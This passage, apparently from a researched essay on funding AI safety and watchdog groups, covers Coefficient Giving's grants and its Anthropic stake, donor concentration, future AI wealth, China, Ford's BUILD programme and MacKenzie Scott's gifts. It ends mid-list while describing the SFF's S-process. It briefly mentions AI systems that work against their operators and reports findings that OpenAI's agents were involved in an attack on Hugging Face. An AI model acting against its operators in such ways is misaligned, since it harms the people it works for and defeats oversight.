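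- Seed grants of $2 million to $20 million pay for launching an organisation over 18 to 36 months.
- Scale grants run from $20 million to more than $200 million.

Founders can apply for the next stage early, even three months into the first. They can pay themselves properly, and the work does not have to be in the United States. Coefficient will also consider public benefit corporations, the form Apollo Research chose. The smallest grant is at least eight times what The Midas Project spent in its first months of full operation.

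Tailwind automatically filters out proposals that are not directly about catastrophic risks from AI, so the software will probably reject a founder's proposal to investigate welfare algorithms. Coefficient is entitled to its priorities, but it now applies them before anyone has read a proposal.

Even so, some watchdogs could benefit. The May recruiting post listed a "high-credibility AI company scorecard" and specialised outside auditors among the organisations still missing. Midas had already been grading companies for more than a year with very little money. Coefficient could have expanded that work, or decided it needed a founder with a different reputation. Berger worries about what he calls the "strategic funder" trap, in which a donor thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost as subcontractors. Coefficient is more likely to make this mistake when it designs an organisation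 and then hires the founder than when it holds an open call, where applicants can propose things its staff had not thought of.

### Two grantees: Epoch AI and Redwood Research

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that collects data on the growth of AI, such as the computing power behind new models and the size of data centres. Epoch's *Funders* lists dates and amounts for nearly all donations of $70,000 or more, and is much fuller than METR's list. Coefficient gave Epoch $8.5 million in general support in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Between those two grants, Coefficient also gave it $2.74 million to track data centres and $600,000 for computing. In March 2025, it had given Epoch $70,000 to improve a mathematics test for AI.

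The October payment is only part of the renewal. Coefficient reports a commitment of $68 million over three years, which is almost exactly three payments of $22.7 million. Counting the two earmarked sums, Epoch had received about $11.8 million for the previous eighteen months, or $7.9 million a year. The new rate is nearly three times as high, which fits Epoch's plan to roughly triple its capacity. About nine-tenths of the money since April 2025 has been unrestricted, so Epoch can assign staff to an unexpected model if one appears.

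Coefficient has supplied about $48 million, or 96 percent, of the $50 million in donations for which Epoch gives amounts, so Epoch's funding is much less varied than its donor list suggests. The only other donor listed for 2026 was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave $646,000. If Coefficient withdrew, Epoch would need about thirty-five donors giving that much to replace one year's instalment.

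Epoch also earns money from contracts, including work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. It aims to charge at least what industry consultants would, and looks for partners that will give it full editorial control over anything it could publish. It doesn't disclose the value of these contracts, so readers can't tell how much of its income comes from developers. Such clients are probably less of a problem for a body that counts chips and publishes its methods than for one that judges whether a company has kept its safety promises.

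Epoch holds some of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares. It argues that if AI advances quickly, the shares will rise just when its work matters most. This is a useful hedge against running short of money in a boom, but in a crash its reserves, its contracts with companies and its main donor's wealth could all shrink together.

Redwood Research works on technical safety, including ways to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their operators. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, reported that it first supported Redwood in 2021 with four general support grants totalling $9.42 million. It reported giving a further $10.7 million in general support in 2022, to cover 18 months, or about $7 million a year.

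*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 4 September 2026) reported that Redwood was running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. That month, Coefficient put its funding for Redwood at more than $70 million over two years. The two figures agree if the $36 million is about one year's share, though it may have been a separate grant. $36 million a year would be five times Redwood's 2022 rate. OpenAI had just brought in Redwood and METR to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. A group with no reserves might have had to turn down such work or ask the company to pay for it.

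### How much of the field one donor supplies

Coefficient publishes a database of grants, but adding them up gives too low a total because some grants are not public. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which counts public grants from two of Coefficient's funds, notes that the sum of the nonpublic ones is unknown. Coefficient's annual totals are a better starting point.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, puts Western philanthropy for AI safety at $250 million to $600 million a year. Coefficient alone committed $351 million in 2025, so the lower figure can't be right for that year if it covers the same work. If the total was $600 million, Coefficient's share was 59 percent and other donors gave about $250 million. If the others gave the same in 2026, Coefficient's $1 billion would make up 80 percent of the total. They have probably given more, since METR alone raised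 $71 million in six months. If they doubled their giving to $500 million, Coefficient's share would be two-thirds.

So a fair guess for 2026 is between two-thirds and four-fifths of the money for catastrophic AI risk, much of which pays for technical research and training rather than scrutiny of companies. Coefficient matters far less to the disability, migrant and digital-rights groups that the European AI & Society Fund supports.

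A grantee's announcement can obscure how concentrated its funding is. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the principal supporters of FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit. But Longterm Wiki (2026) records a three-year, $28.7 million grant from Coefficient to FAR.AI in September 2025. If the announced total includes that grant, Coefficient supplied roughly 95 percent of the money.

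Coefficient also influences money it doesn't control by advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give. Tuna and Moskovitz intended this, and it saves each new donor from building a staff. It also means that if a group has ten donors, they may all have relied on the same few advisers and could all stop giving on the same advice.

### What one large donor can do, and what can go wrong

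In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to students who wanted to run a summer programme for future safety researchers. The programme became MATS, whose first official cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now takes about a hundred people at a time. A committee of eighteen foundations might also have made the first grant, but it would have been less likely to increase it every year. Coefficient's speed and size also help. Epoch can offer an engineer a three-year contract, while groups on the European fund's Build grants can offer two years at most.

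The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 showed the danger of depending on one rich donor. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the field's largest donors, and his Future Fund could not pay many of the grants it had promised.

Moskovitz and Tuna are in a far stronger position. According to Forbes India, Moskovitz has a personal fortune of about $11 billion and their foundation has about $10 billion, plus money in other charitable accounts. If they gave $2 billion a year to all causes and earned no investment returns, that $21 billion would last about ten years. They want to give away most of their money as fast as they can, so their grantees will eventually need other donors even if nothing goes wrong.

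Funding could fall sooner, because much of the field's money depends on AI companies' share prices. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asks how likely it is that the leading developers will lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One commenter cited an AI model's estimate of 10 percent but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are both heavily exposed to such a fall. According to another comment, this may be fine, since safety funding would be worth less if AI stalled. That seems too optimistic, because after a crash companies would have less money for their own safety teams, and models already in use would still need checking.

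A dominant donor also affects who works in the field. When a commenter on the recruiting post asked why Coefficient found it so hard to hire, the grantmaker replied that generalist roles often suited recent graduates and named four who had done well. Another commenter pointed out that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. People also move easily between Coefficient and its grantees. Berger's letter mentions that his wife had joined MATS as a research manager. He was right to disclose this, and the appointment may be entirely deserved, but in a field this small it is hard to find people to decide grants who have no friends among the applicants.

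Donors who share the same judgement also make the same mistakes. Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, when OpenAI described itself mainly as a safety effort. A commenter on the recruiting post called that grant "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight" and wanted a public account of what went wrong. Five independent donors of equal size would also have backed some bad projects, though probably not all the same ones.

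Critics have used this concentration of funding to argue against the whole field. David Sacks claimed in November 2025 that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Fortune (2025) reports that he relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces much of the money behind hundreds of groups to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin. By Weiss-Blatt's count, the four donors had together given more than $1 billion. A map by Weiss-Blatt gives a total of $2.9 billion, but this includes projected money as well as past grants, so the groups have not received all of it.

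Weiss-Blatt is right that these few donors matter, but Sacks's conclusion doesn't follow. The voters who restricted data centres in November 2026 were mostly worried about noise and electricity bills, which they could notice without any donor funding. The fact that groups share funders also doesn't show whether a particular finding is wrong.

The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleges a "premeditated effort" to slow AI development and links Encode, METR and Redwood to it. Some of the links are thin. It connects one activist to effective altruism partly through a 2015 forum account and a 2016 conference talk, and Encode through the list of funders that Encode published. That disclosure helped a critic, but the list would have done more damage if a hostile reporter had dug it up. A better defence than secrecy is to have some donors, such as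 METR's supporters Packard and Pew, who are much harder to fit into a story about effective altruism.

### The stake in Anthropic

Coefficient's grantees are in an awkward position because the philanthropy behind it owns part of Anthropic, a company they scrutinise. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and in early 2025 he and Tuna moved the shares into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna told Forbes India that they wanted any "significant financial return" to go back into philanthropy, and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Moskovitz and Tuna own no part of OpenAI.

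Forbes India estimated the stake at $500 million in mid-November 2025. Investors had valued Anthropic at $183 billion that September. The company listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, an Associated Press story. If the estimate used the September valuation, the same shares would now be worth about $4 billion. The figure is probably lower, because new investors have diluted older ones and the vehicle may have sold some shares.

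Moving the shares ended the couple's personal financial interest in them, which answers the cruder accusations, but the philanthropy still has a financial interest. If its stake is worth $4 billion, it loses $40 million when Anthropic's share price falls 1 percent, which is more than the reported grant to Redwood. A charity's directors may want its investments to do well for unselfish reasons.

It is much less clear that this affects grantees. Epoch and Redwood own none of the philanthropy's shares and get nothing if the shares rise. A critical report by Redwood would hardly move the share price of a company worth $1.5 trillion. Coefficient might avoid backing a campaign to shut Anthropic down, but it might avoid that anyway, since many of its staff presumably think a careful developer is better than a careless one. Outsiders can't tell these motives apart, and perhaps Coefficient can't either.

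The conflict of interest also extends to work on other companies. Redwood and METR's findings about OpenAI's agents damaged Anthropic's main competitor. Coefficient, which funded Redwood, advises a philanthropy that holds shares in Anthropic and none in OpenAI. There is no sign that the stake influenced the investigation, and OpenAI chose the investigators itself. Redwood would still have been wise to mention the stake prominently, because OpenAI's supporters were bound to find it.

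*Who Funds the Watchdogs* makes a similar point about Tallinn, who led the same 2021 funding round and is the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. The article accepts that SaferAI's ratings, which included three downgrades, don't look simply favourable. But it argues that an institute evaluating a drug would have to disclose such ties however harsh its verdict, while no regulator requires this in AI. SaferAI could adopt a disclosure policy without waiting for a regulator to require it.

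Selling the shares would remove the conflict. That was difficult while Anthropic was private, and by the rough estimate above, a sale in November 2025 would also have left the philanthropy with about $3.5 billion less to give away. Investors often can't sell for some months after a listing. After that, the only argument for keeping the shares is that they may rise further, and a philanthropy that funds the scrutiny of Anthropic has a good reason to give up that chance.

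### The money still to come

The listing has made many more people rich enough to fund this work. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. The company is also putting 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund, a stake worth $75 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's employees take part in a scheme that matches their donations. For early employees, the scheme added three dollars to each one they gave, so a gift of $100,000 became $400,000.

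The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns 26 percent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion. Its giving has been small so far. In December 2025 it announced $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to more than 200 nonprofits, around $200,000 each. It has also promised $25 billion for curing diseases and what it calls AI resilience, but without a timetable. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) explains that the foundation is legally a public charity and has no minimum annual payout. A private foundation of its size would have to pay out about 5 percent, or $6.5 billion, every year.

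Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. According to Stan, the forecast assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI complete their listings. Such forecasts differ mostly because nobody knows how much of the wealth donors will actually give away or how fast they will spend it. The first two rows of the table use the figures above. The third row assumes that the founders together own a tenth of Anthropic, and the last assumes that employees and early investors give away shares worth $75 billion.

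| Source | Value of shares | Giving per year at 5% | At 10% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public benefit fund | $75 billion | $3.75 billion | $7.5 billion | $18.75 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | $13 billion | $32.5 billion |
| Anthropic's founders (assumed) | $120 billion | $6 billion | $12 billion | $30 billion |
| Employees and early investors (assumed) | $75 billion | $3.75 billion | $7.5 billion | $18.75 billion |
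| Total | $400 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion | $100 billion |

The same fortune can therefore support a forecast of $20 billion or $100 billion. A donor who expects AI to transform the world within five years would spend faster than one who wants a permanent institution. The highest rate would use up the money in about four years. If shares fell by 80 percent, Berger's $40 billion a year would become $8 billion.

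These totals cover every cause, from medicine to animal welfare. If one-twentieth of $40 billion went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, twice what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. ChinaTalk predicts well over $1 billion for Western AI safety philanthropy next year, and the May recruiting post mentions tens of billions for AI safety and governance, including investments, over several years. Neither gives a separate figure for groups that scrutinise the companies, so those groups can't assume they will receive any of this money. Anthropic has said it will keep its own safety research inside the company, and gave AI's effects on jobs as one possible use of its fund.

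If the money does come, finding people to spend it on will be harder than finding donors. METR already has posts it can't fill, and Coefficient is short of grantmakers. Leicht predicts that new donors in politics will either overload the few existing groups or not give at all. To avoid both outcomes, donors could fund training and smaller groups now, and accept that some of these will fail.

### Which safeguards could make the gifts acceptable

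METR refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, as it must because it assesses those companies. A group that campaigns on facial recognition has less reason to refuse money from an Anthropic engineer, because Anthropic has little stake in its findings. For groups in between, the donor's influence depends on how the gift is arranged.

Separate control of the foundation and the company matters most. In the 1990s, California let nonprofit health insurers become businesses only after their charitable assets had gone to new foundations with their own boards. The OpenAI Foundation shares all but one of its board members with the company. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, which OpenAI had subpoenaed, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the two were "tied together, not just at the hips but at the ankles". The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, which defenders of OpenAI's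 arrangement cite, has a fully independent board. It controls a drug company and spends the profits on research.

Anthropic's fund does no better on this test, because Anthropic will wholly own it. The fund also can't use its shares for lobbying or political gifts, so it could not pay for a campaign like Encode's. Gifts from the founders and employees are more promising. Anthropic can't take back shares that someone has irrevocably given to an independent charity, though three-quarters of a matched gift came from the company.

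The new owner should then sell the shares. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, wants the OpenAI Foundation to diversify in case AI valuations collapse. Diversifying would also reduce the foundation's financial interest in what its grantees publish. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, sees the foundation's stake in the company as an advantage, since the foundation has more to give when the company succeeds. That helps grantees such as hospitals, but it is a poor arrangement for a watchdog, because a watchdog's best work may lower the shares' value.

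Grantees can set terms too. They can ask for the whole sum at the start, so that the donor has nothing to withdraw until renewal, and they can limit any one AI donor to a tenth of their income. Under that limit, a group with an annual income of $1 million could accept up to $100,000 a year from an Anthropic founder, or $300,000 for three years. If it published the gift and the founder refused to renew it after a critical report, readers could judge whether the report was the reason.

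One early case is encouraging. PICO California, a network of faith and community organisers, belongs to the Eyes on OpenAI coalition and accepted $450,000 in general support from the OpenAI Foundation. Its director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, said the money came with no limits on advocacy beyond the usual charity rules, and that PICO would stay in the coalition. But this is a single case, and PICO has a reason to stay polite because it wants the foundation to give much more. The foundation's grants may have silenced other groups, which would be unlikely to say so.

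Some critics called OpenAI's separate $2 million programme for research into AI harms "grantwashing", by which they meant that small grants can tie researchers to the company while the biggest risks go unexamined. Researchers could take the money, but only if someone outside OpenAI chose both the research questions and who gets the grants.

### China

None of these safeguards would help a Chinese group that wanted to scrutinise Chinese AI companies, because it could hardly get the money. ChinaTalk reports that independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money". A graduate in Beijing who worries about AI risk can find a few badly paid doctoral places and a handful of jobs, while a graduate in San Francisco or London can have a well-paid career working on the problem.

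China has enough rich people to change this. Its 539 billionaires are worth $2.2 trillion, about a quarter of what American billionaires own. But Chinese charities received only about $21 billion in donations in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77 percent of the Chinese total, and companies that depend on official goodwill are unlikely to fund a watchdog. In the United States, individuals gave 67 percent and companies 7 percent.

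The law explains much of the gap. China's 2016 Charity Law requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and it places charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The government wants private money to go to schools, hospitals and poor families, and most large donors comply, with 70 percent of the biggest philanthropists giving to education. A donor who wanted to fund a group that criticised government use of AI would be asking that same government for approval. Corruption scandals have also made the public wary of giving.

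The Overseas NGO Law, also from 2016, makes it hard to turn to foreign money instead. Foreign nonprofits must register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public-security authorities oversee the system. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that many Chinese nonprofits received 80 to 90 percent of their money from abroad before the law, and the same share from domestic sources a few years later. Project Tailwind can generally support work outside the United States, but Coefficient could not simply send $2 million to a founder in Beijing.

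State bodies therefore do most of China's work on AI safety. Shanghai AI Lab has a dedicated safety programme and accounts for about a tenth of the papers in one database of Chinese research on frontier safety. The lab also builds advanced models, and its head, Zhou Bowen, chairs the national working group on AI safety standards. China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, launched in February 2025, is a network of people employed at universities and state institutes, and has no staff or budget of its own.

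Some private Chinese companies sell safety services, which provides a living for a few technologists, but their customers, like Apollo Research's, are AI companies. ChinaTalk acknowledges that the state's work matters but argues that it can't replace small independent groups that pursue an idea before officials think it important. Foreign evaluators can fill part of the gap because several Chinese developers publish models that anyone may download and test. However, these evaluators can't interview the developers' staff or check whether a company has kept a promise to a Chinese ministry.

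## The Ford Foundation's BUILD programme: a test of long, flexible grants

Epoch AI can plan three years ahead because Coefficient has promised it money for that long. Many groups that scrutinise AI companies want the same kind of multi-year, unrestricted grant. The best evidence on whether such grants strengthen organisations comes from outside AI. One of the largest trials was the Ford Foundation's Building Institutions and Networks (BUILD) programme for social justice groups, which is unrelated to the European fund's Build grants.

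### Five years of money and a two-line budget

Ford committed $1 billion to BUILD in 2015, made the first grants in 2016 and committed another $1 billion in 2021. By November 2025 it had spent $1.9 billion on 574 organisations in 47 countries, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *$2 Billion Later, Ford Scraps Its Institution-Building Program* (2025). That averages about $3.3 million per organisation, or $660,000 a year, roughly ten times the average Build grant in Europe.

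Each grant lasted five years and had only two budget lines, one for general support and one for strengthening the organisation itself, such as its financial systems, management, fundraising, board or security. The grantee decided what needed strengthening. According to the development news service Devex, some groups, especially in poorer countries, struggled at first with so much freedom after years of itemised project budgets. Ford also provided consultants and brought grantees together to learn from each other.

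Groups could not apply for BUILD grants. Ford's programme teams chose from organisations the foundation already funded, as Root (2025) explains in *The Ford Foundation’s BUILD initiative is over — but its influence isn't*. Darren Walker, then Ford's president, told the Chronicle that some of the foundation's staff had resisted the idea of long, flexible grants. The finance department disliked five-year grants, and programme officers feared losing the control that project grants gave them.

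### What the grantees reported

Ford twice hired the consultancy NIRAS to evaluate BUILD. The first contract was worth about $3.6 million, according to NIRAS's *A participatory, iterative and adaptive developmental evaluation of the Ford Foundation’s BUILD* (2020), and the second was worth €2 million, according to NIRAS (2023).

The second evaluation, *Longitudinal evaluation of BUILD* (Dwyer-Voss, Bisiaux and colleagues, 2025), covered the 289 groups that received their first grant between 2016 and 2019. The median group had an annual budget of $2.3 million, and BUILD supplied 18 percent of it. The evaluators surveyed all 289 groups and analysed 110 complete replies. They also interviewed leaders of 27 groups for at least 90 minutes each, held four focus groups, and compared what they heard with grant reports, news coverage and government documents.

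Of the 110 groups, 83 percent said BUILD had contributed "to a large extent" to their ability to achieve their mission, up from 70 percent in 2021. Seventy-eight percent said the same of its help with strategy. Most (85 percent) thought they were more financially resilient than before BUILD, and 76 percent said it had helped them raise new money. More than half had used it to persuade other donors to make their grants longer or more flexible.

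The findings on staff were weaker. Only 38 percent of American groups said BUILD had helped them invest in keeping and developing staff, compared with 54 percent of groups in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East.

Donors used to support the National Employment Law Project, an American workers' rights group, during recessions and lose interest when jobs were plentiful. BUILD gave it $12 million over five years, which paid for its first human resources team and more fundraising and advocacy staff. Its assets grew from less than $14 million in 2016 to more than $26 million in 2024, with help from other foundations. Donors may treat AI watchdogs similarly, giving after a frightening incident and losing interest in a quiet year.

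### How much the reserves grew

A group's reserve is the money it could spend freely if its income stopped, usually measured without buildings or restricted grants. Dividing the reserve by monthly spending gives the number of months the group could keep operating. Before BUILD, 40 percent of Ford's grantees had reserves of less than three months.

Dwyer-Voss and colleagues found usable accounts for only 22 groups. Reserves had grown at 17 of them and shrunk at five, in some cases because spending had risen. The main text of their report gives a median gain of 3.7 months over a five-year grant, but an appendix shows that the evaluators projected this figure by multiplying the median yearly gain of 0.73 months by five. The median gain they measured, over periods of three to six years, was 0.9 months. The average was four months because a few groups gained much more than the rest.

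BUILD's share of the growth in reserves is also unclear. Among groups whose reserves grew, the average increase was 2.1 times the size of the BUILD grant, so even a group that saved its whole grant would have needed other money for more than half of such an increase. BUILD may have helped to attract that money, but the evaluators say they don't know what other factors contributed.

Reserves can still matter a great deal in a bad year. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil-rights law organisation, built a reserve with BUILD's help. It says the grant and the reserve let it keep all its staff early in the pandemic, until donations resumed in the summer of 2020.

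### Trouble at the end of the grants

By 2024, 85 percent of the groups said BUILD had contributed to at least one harmful effect on their finances, up from half in 2021. The most common, at 38 percent, was that uncertainty about Ford's plans had disrupted their own. Thirty percent said BUILD had paid for growth they could not sustain, and 19 percent said they had become more dependent on Ford. Only 13 percent thought other donors had pulled back because BUILD grantees seemed to have enough money.

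Ford could have avoided much of this by telling groups its plans earlier. In early 2024, 56 percent of the groups that had started in 2019 still didn't know what would follow their grants, which were due to end that year. Some grantees had begun to cut back in the third year in case nothing followed, so their five-year grants worked more like three-year ones. The National Employment Law Project had a better experience because Ford's staff began preparing it for the end of the grant as soon as it received the money.

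Ford then ended the programme, shortly before a new president, Heather Gerken, took over in November 2025. Walker said this would give her room to decide what came next. He also said grantees can now decide how to spend 80 percent of the money Ford gives each year, up from 20 percent when he arrived in 2013. Ford has promised to pay all existing grants in full. Amber Hamilton, who has led several American nonprofits, told Root that when a foundation rethinks its model, it passes the cost on to groups without "million dollar cushions".

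### What the evaluation cannot show

Ford chose groups it already knew and presumably thought promising. Many of them would probably have grown without BUILD, and the evaluators had no comparison group to show by how much. Ford could have drawn lots among equally suitable grantees, or the evaluators could have compared the tax returns of American grantees with those of similar groups, so their claim that there "can be" no control group is too strong.

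Most of the evidence also comes from leaders judging their own funder. At the time of the survey, 26 of the 110 groups were still waiting to hear whether Ford would give them more money. Only five knew they would get nothing further, too few for the evaluators to analyse separately. The survey therefore provides very little evidence about groups that had lost Ford's money.

The evidence for a second five-year grant is limited. Among groups that had received one, 91 percent (29 of 32) said BUILD contributed to their mission to a large extent, compared with 84 percent (21 of 25) of those that had moved to other Ford money and 77 percent (20 of 26) of those still waiting. These samples are small, and Ford's staff, who recorded no common criteria for renewal, may have renewed the most successful groups.

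Ford cancelled a second round of research that could have followed the groups for longer after their grants ended. It cited the clear findings of the first round and its change of leadership.

### MacKenzie Scott's gifts

MacKenzie Scott, whose fortune comes from Amazon shares, goes further than Ford did. Most of her gifts arrive unannounced, with no limits on how or when the recipient spends them. The median gift is $5 million, equal to 77 percent of the recipient's budget for the previous year.

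The Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP), which researches and advises foundations, studied these gifts for three years. Its final-year report, *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025), draws on replies from 813 recipients, 43 percent of those eligible for the survey. It also compares the tax returns of about 1,100 recipients with those of nonprofits of similar size, field and sources of income. CEP has received $10 million from Scott but paid for the study with other donors' money, including some from Ford, whose BUILD director sat on the study's advisory group.

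Two years after the gift, the median recipient's spending had grown by nearly 50 percent, compared with about 25 percent at the similar nonprofits. Recipients had twice as many months of spending in reserve. Half said the gift had made fundraising easier, and 13 percent said fundraising was harder. Two-thirds had hired staff with the money, typically two people at organisations with a median staff of 50.

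This is stronger evidence than Ford's, but it also has gaps. Scott's team looked for stable finances, a record of results and experienced leaders. Matching on size and field can't account for good leadership. Only 512 recipients had filed a tax return for the second year after their gift. The comparison also covers different years for different groups, while the pandemic and inflation were affecting everyone's budgets.

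Many donors fear a funding cliff, in which a group expands on a large gift and then faces a sudden drop in income when it runs out. CEP also surveyed 243 foundation leaders, and 62 percent of those who answered the question named this as one of the main drawbacks of Scott's approach. Recipients were less worried, with only 7 percent expecting a lot of difficulty in covering continuing costs and another 21 percent expecting some. Those whose gifts dated from 2020 were no more worried than the rest. Of the groups that had hired staff with the gift, 97 percent had kept the posts.

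However, most of these groups had not yet reached the cliff. The median recipient from 2020 still had 40 percent of the money, and only 15 percent had spent it all. Smith Arrillaga and colleagues don't report separately on the groups that had spent it all. *Emerging Impacts* (Buteau, Smith Arrillaga and Im, 2023), an earlier report from the same study, concluded that funders' fears had not come true. The final report is more careful and says the full effects may take decades to understand. According to Panorama Global, Scott has also begun to give to some groups again, which will postpone the cliff for them.

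A survey of this kind can also miss the worst cases, because a group that has closed doesn't reply. CEP dropped 16 recipients from its list because it could not reach their leaders. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Benefits Data Trust received $25 million from Scott and former Microsoft head Steve Ballmer between 2020 and 2022, and collapsed two years later. The president of the National Employment Law Project cites the collapse as a warning about growing too fast.

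### The same $1.5 million, given in two ways

A hypothetical AI watchdog shows how the terms of a grant could produce such effects. Other donors already pay for its director and rent. A foundation offers it $1.5 million over five years, or $300,000 a year, to employ its first technologist. Each year, salary and benefits cost $250,000, computing costs $20,000, and the extra bookkeeping and office space cost $30,000.

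Suppose first that the money comes as five one-year project grants, with anything unspent going back to the foundation. Finding a technologist takes four months, so the watchdog can offer only an eight-month contract. It returns the $83,000 in unspent salary, and its reserve stays at zero. In the worst case, each technologist leaves when the contract ends and the search starts again. The watchdog then has a technologist for 40 of the 60 months and returns about $417,000 in total.

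Suppose instead that the foundation promises the whole sum at the start, without restrictions. The search still takes four months, but the watchdog can offer a permanent job. If the person hired stays, the group has a technologist for 56 months. It also keeps the $83,000, enough to pay the technologist for four months after the grant ends. If the foundation pays all the money on the first day and the group earns 4 percent a year on what it hasn't spent, it gains roughly another $150,000. With that, the reserve would cover about eleven months of the technologist's pay, enough time to look for another donor.

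The five-year grant removes one reason for the technologist to leave, but an AI company can still make a better offer.

### Which findings apply to AI groups

The findings on reserves and planning should apply best to AI watchdogs. A group that may keep unspent money will have larger reserves whatever its subject, and uncertainty about renewal disrupts an AI evaluator's plans as much as a women's rights group's. BUILD also supported a few organisations that resemble AI watchdogs, such as Citizen Lab in Toronto, which investigates spyware, and the Mexican digital-rights group R3D, but Dwyer-Voss and colleagues don't give separate results for them.

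Size is a larger difference. The median recipient of a Scott gift had a budget of $7 million, while The Midas Project took in less than $75,000 in 2024. CEP found that recipients with budgets below $2.8 million reported no more problems than larger ones, but even the smallest had a budget of $250,000. Among groups that relied on BUILD for more than 30 percent of their budget, 97 percent said it contributed to their mission to a large extent, compared with 78 percent of the others. Small AI groups with few donors might gain just as much, but they would also be at most risk when the grants ended.

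Flexible grants help groups that work on a quickly changing subject. With BUILD's support, the Mexican group FUNDAR began helping the families of 43 students who disappeared in 2014. This work was new to FUNDAR, and a project grant would probably not have covered it. An AI watchdog with equally flexible funding could have moved its technologist from work on school chatbots to work on AI agents in the week after the Hugging Face attack.

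The findings are less useful on pay, because few of these organisations had to compete with employers like OpenAI, and help with staffing was among the weaker results for American groups. Pay in AI also rises fast. If the invented watchdog's technologist needs a 10 percent raise every year, that person's salary and benefits alone will cost $1.53 million over five years, more than the whole grant. A five-year grant to an AI group therefore needs either a clause that raises payments along with salaries or a top-up halfway through.

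Results also took time. Of the groups that started in 2016, 85 percent said BUILD had contributed to their mission to a large extent, compared with 74 percent of those that started in 2019. A donor who expects AI to transform the world within three years may not want to wait that long, but could still give unrestricted money and pay it all at once, so that a watchdog could employ two technologists for two and a half years instead of one for five.

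### The case for short grants

Both Ford and Scott chose groups with a track record, so their results are weak evidence about new ones. Many AI groups are only a few years old, and a donor can't know whether an untested founder will be any good, so Coefficient's Tailwind grants of 9 to 18 months for new founders seem sensible. The field may also change after a donor has chosen a group. A foundation that picked a watchdog in 2021 for its work on facial recognition might have preferred a different one after the release of ChatGPT.

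CEP asked foundation leaders who wanted to give more large, long-term, unrestricted grants why they hadn't done so. About a quarter said that committing money for future years could put their own foundation at financial risk. That worry is reasonable for a donor whose wealth is in AI shares. Other foundation leaders said that a funder who asks for no reports misses a chance to learn what works.

The strongest argument for short grants is that they let a donor stop funding groups that fail. Suppose a foundation gives ten watchdogs $300,000 a year each, and three have clearly failed by the end of the second year. With one-year grants, it can stop funding those three and save $900,000 on each over the next three years. The $2.7 million would pay for nine years of a technologist's work elsewhere. The seven good groups might lose 16 months each to vacancies, as in the worst case above, which also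 comes to about nine years. The foundation would also get back the salaries unspent during those vacancies, so a simple count slightly favours short grants.

That count treats five technologists who stay eight months each as equal to one who stays nearly five years, but the one who stays is more useful in work that depends on remembering what a company promised three years ago or knowing whom to call in a legislature. This matters less for an evaluator that runs the same test on every new model, which could replace people more easily than a watchdog that relies on former employees' trust.

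A foundation can get most of the benefits of both with a rolling grant, in which it always decides a year ahead whether to continue funding. At the end of the first year it confirms or refuses the money for the third, and so on. A group that disappoints by the end of the second year then costs the foundation $900,000 instead of $600,000, but employees can count on at least a year's pay. A new group could start with a single one-year grant and move to the rolling kind if it does well. Ford's BUILD team aimed to discuss the future with each group at least a year before its grant ended, but this was only an internal goal, whereas a rolling grant would require the foundation to decide by then.

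## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: choosing groups and judging their results

A donor who promises a group five years of unrestricted money, as Ford did, has to choose well at the start. Ford picked from groups its staff already knew. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, asks about a dozen people to judge the same applicants and doesn't require them to agree.

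The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed about $2 million in a round at the end of 2019 and expected to distribute $34.9 million from its 2025 round, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and its account of the 2025 results. *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (Estonian World, 2026) puts the total so far at about $150 million for more than 300 projects. Most of the 2025 money, about $29 million, went to work on AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Coefficient Giving gives far more, but the fund publishes enough detail to show where the support for each grant came from.

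### How the S-process works

The fund calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". It has five steps:

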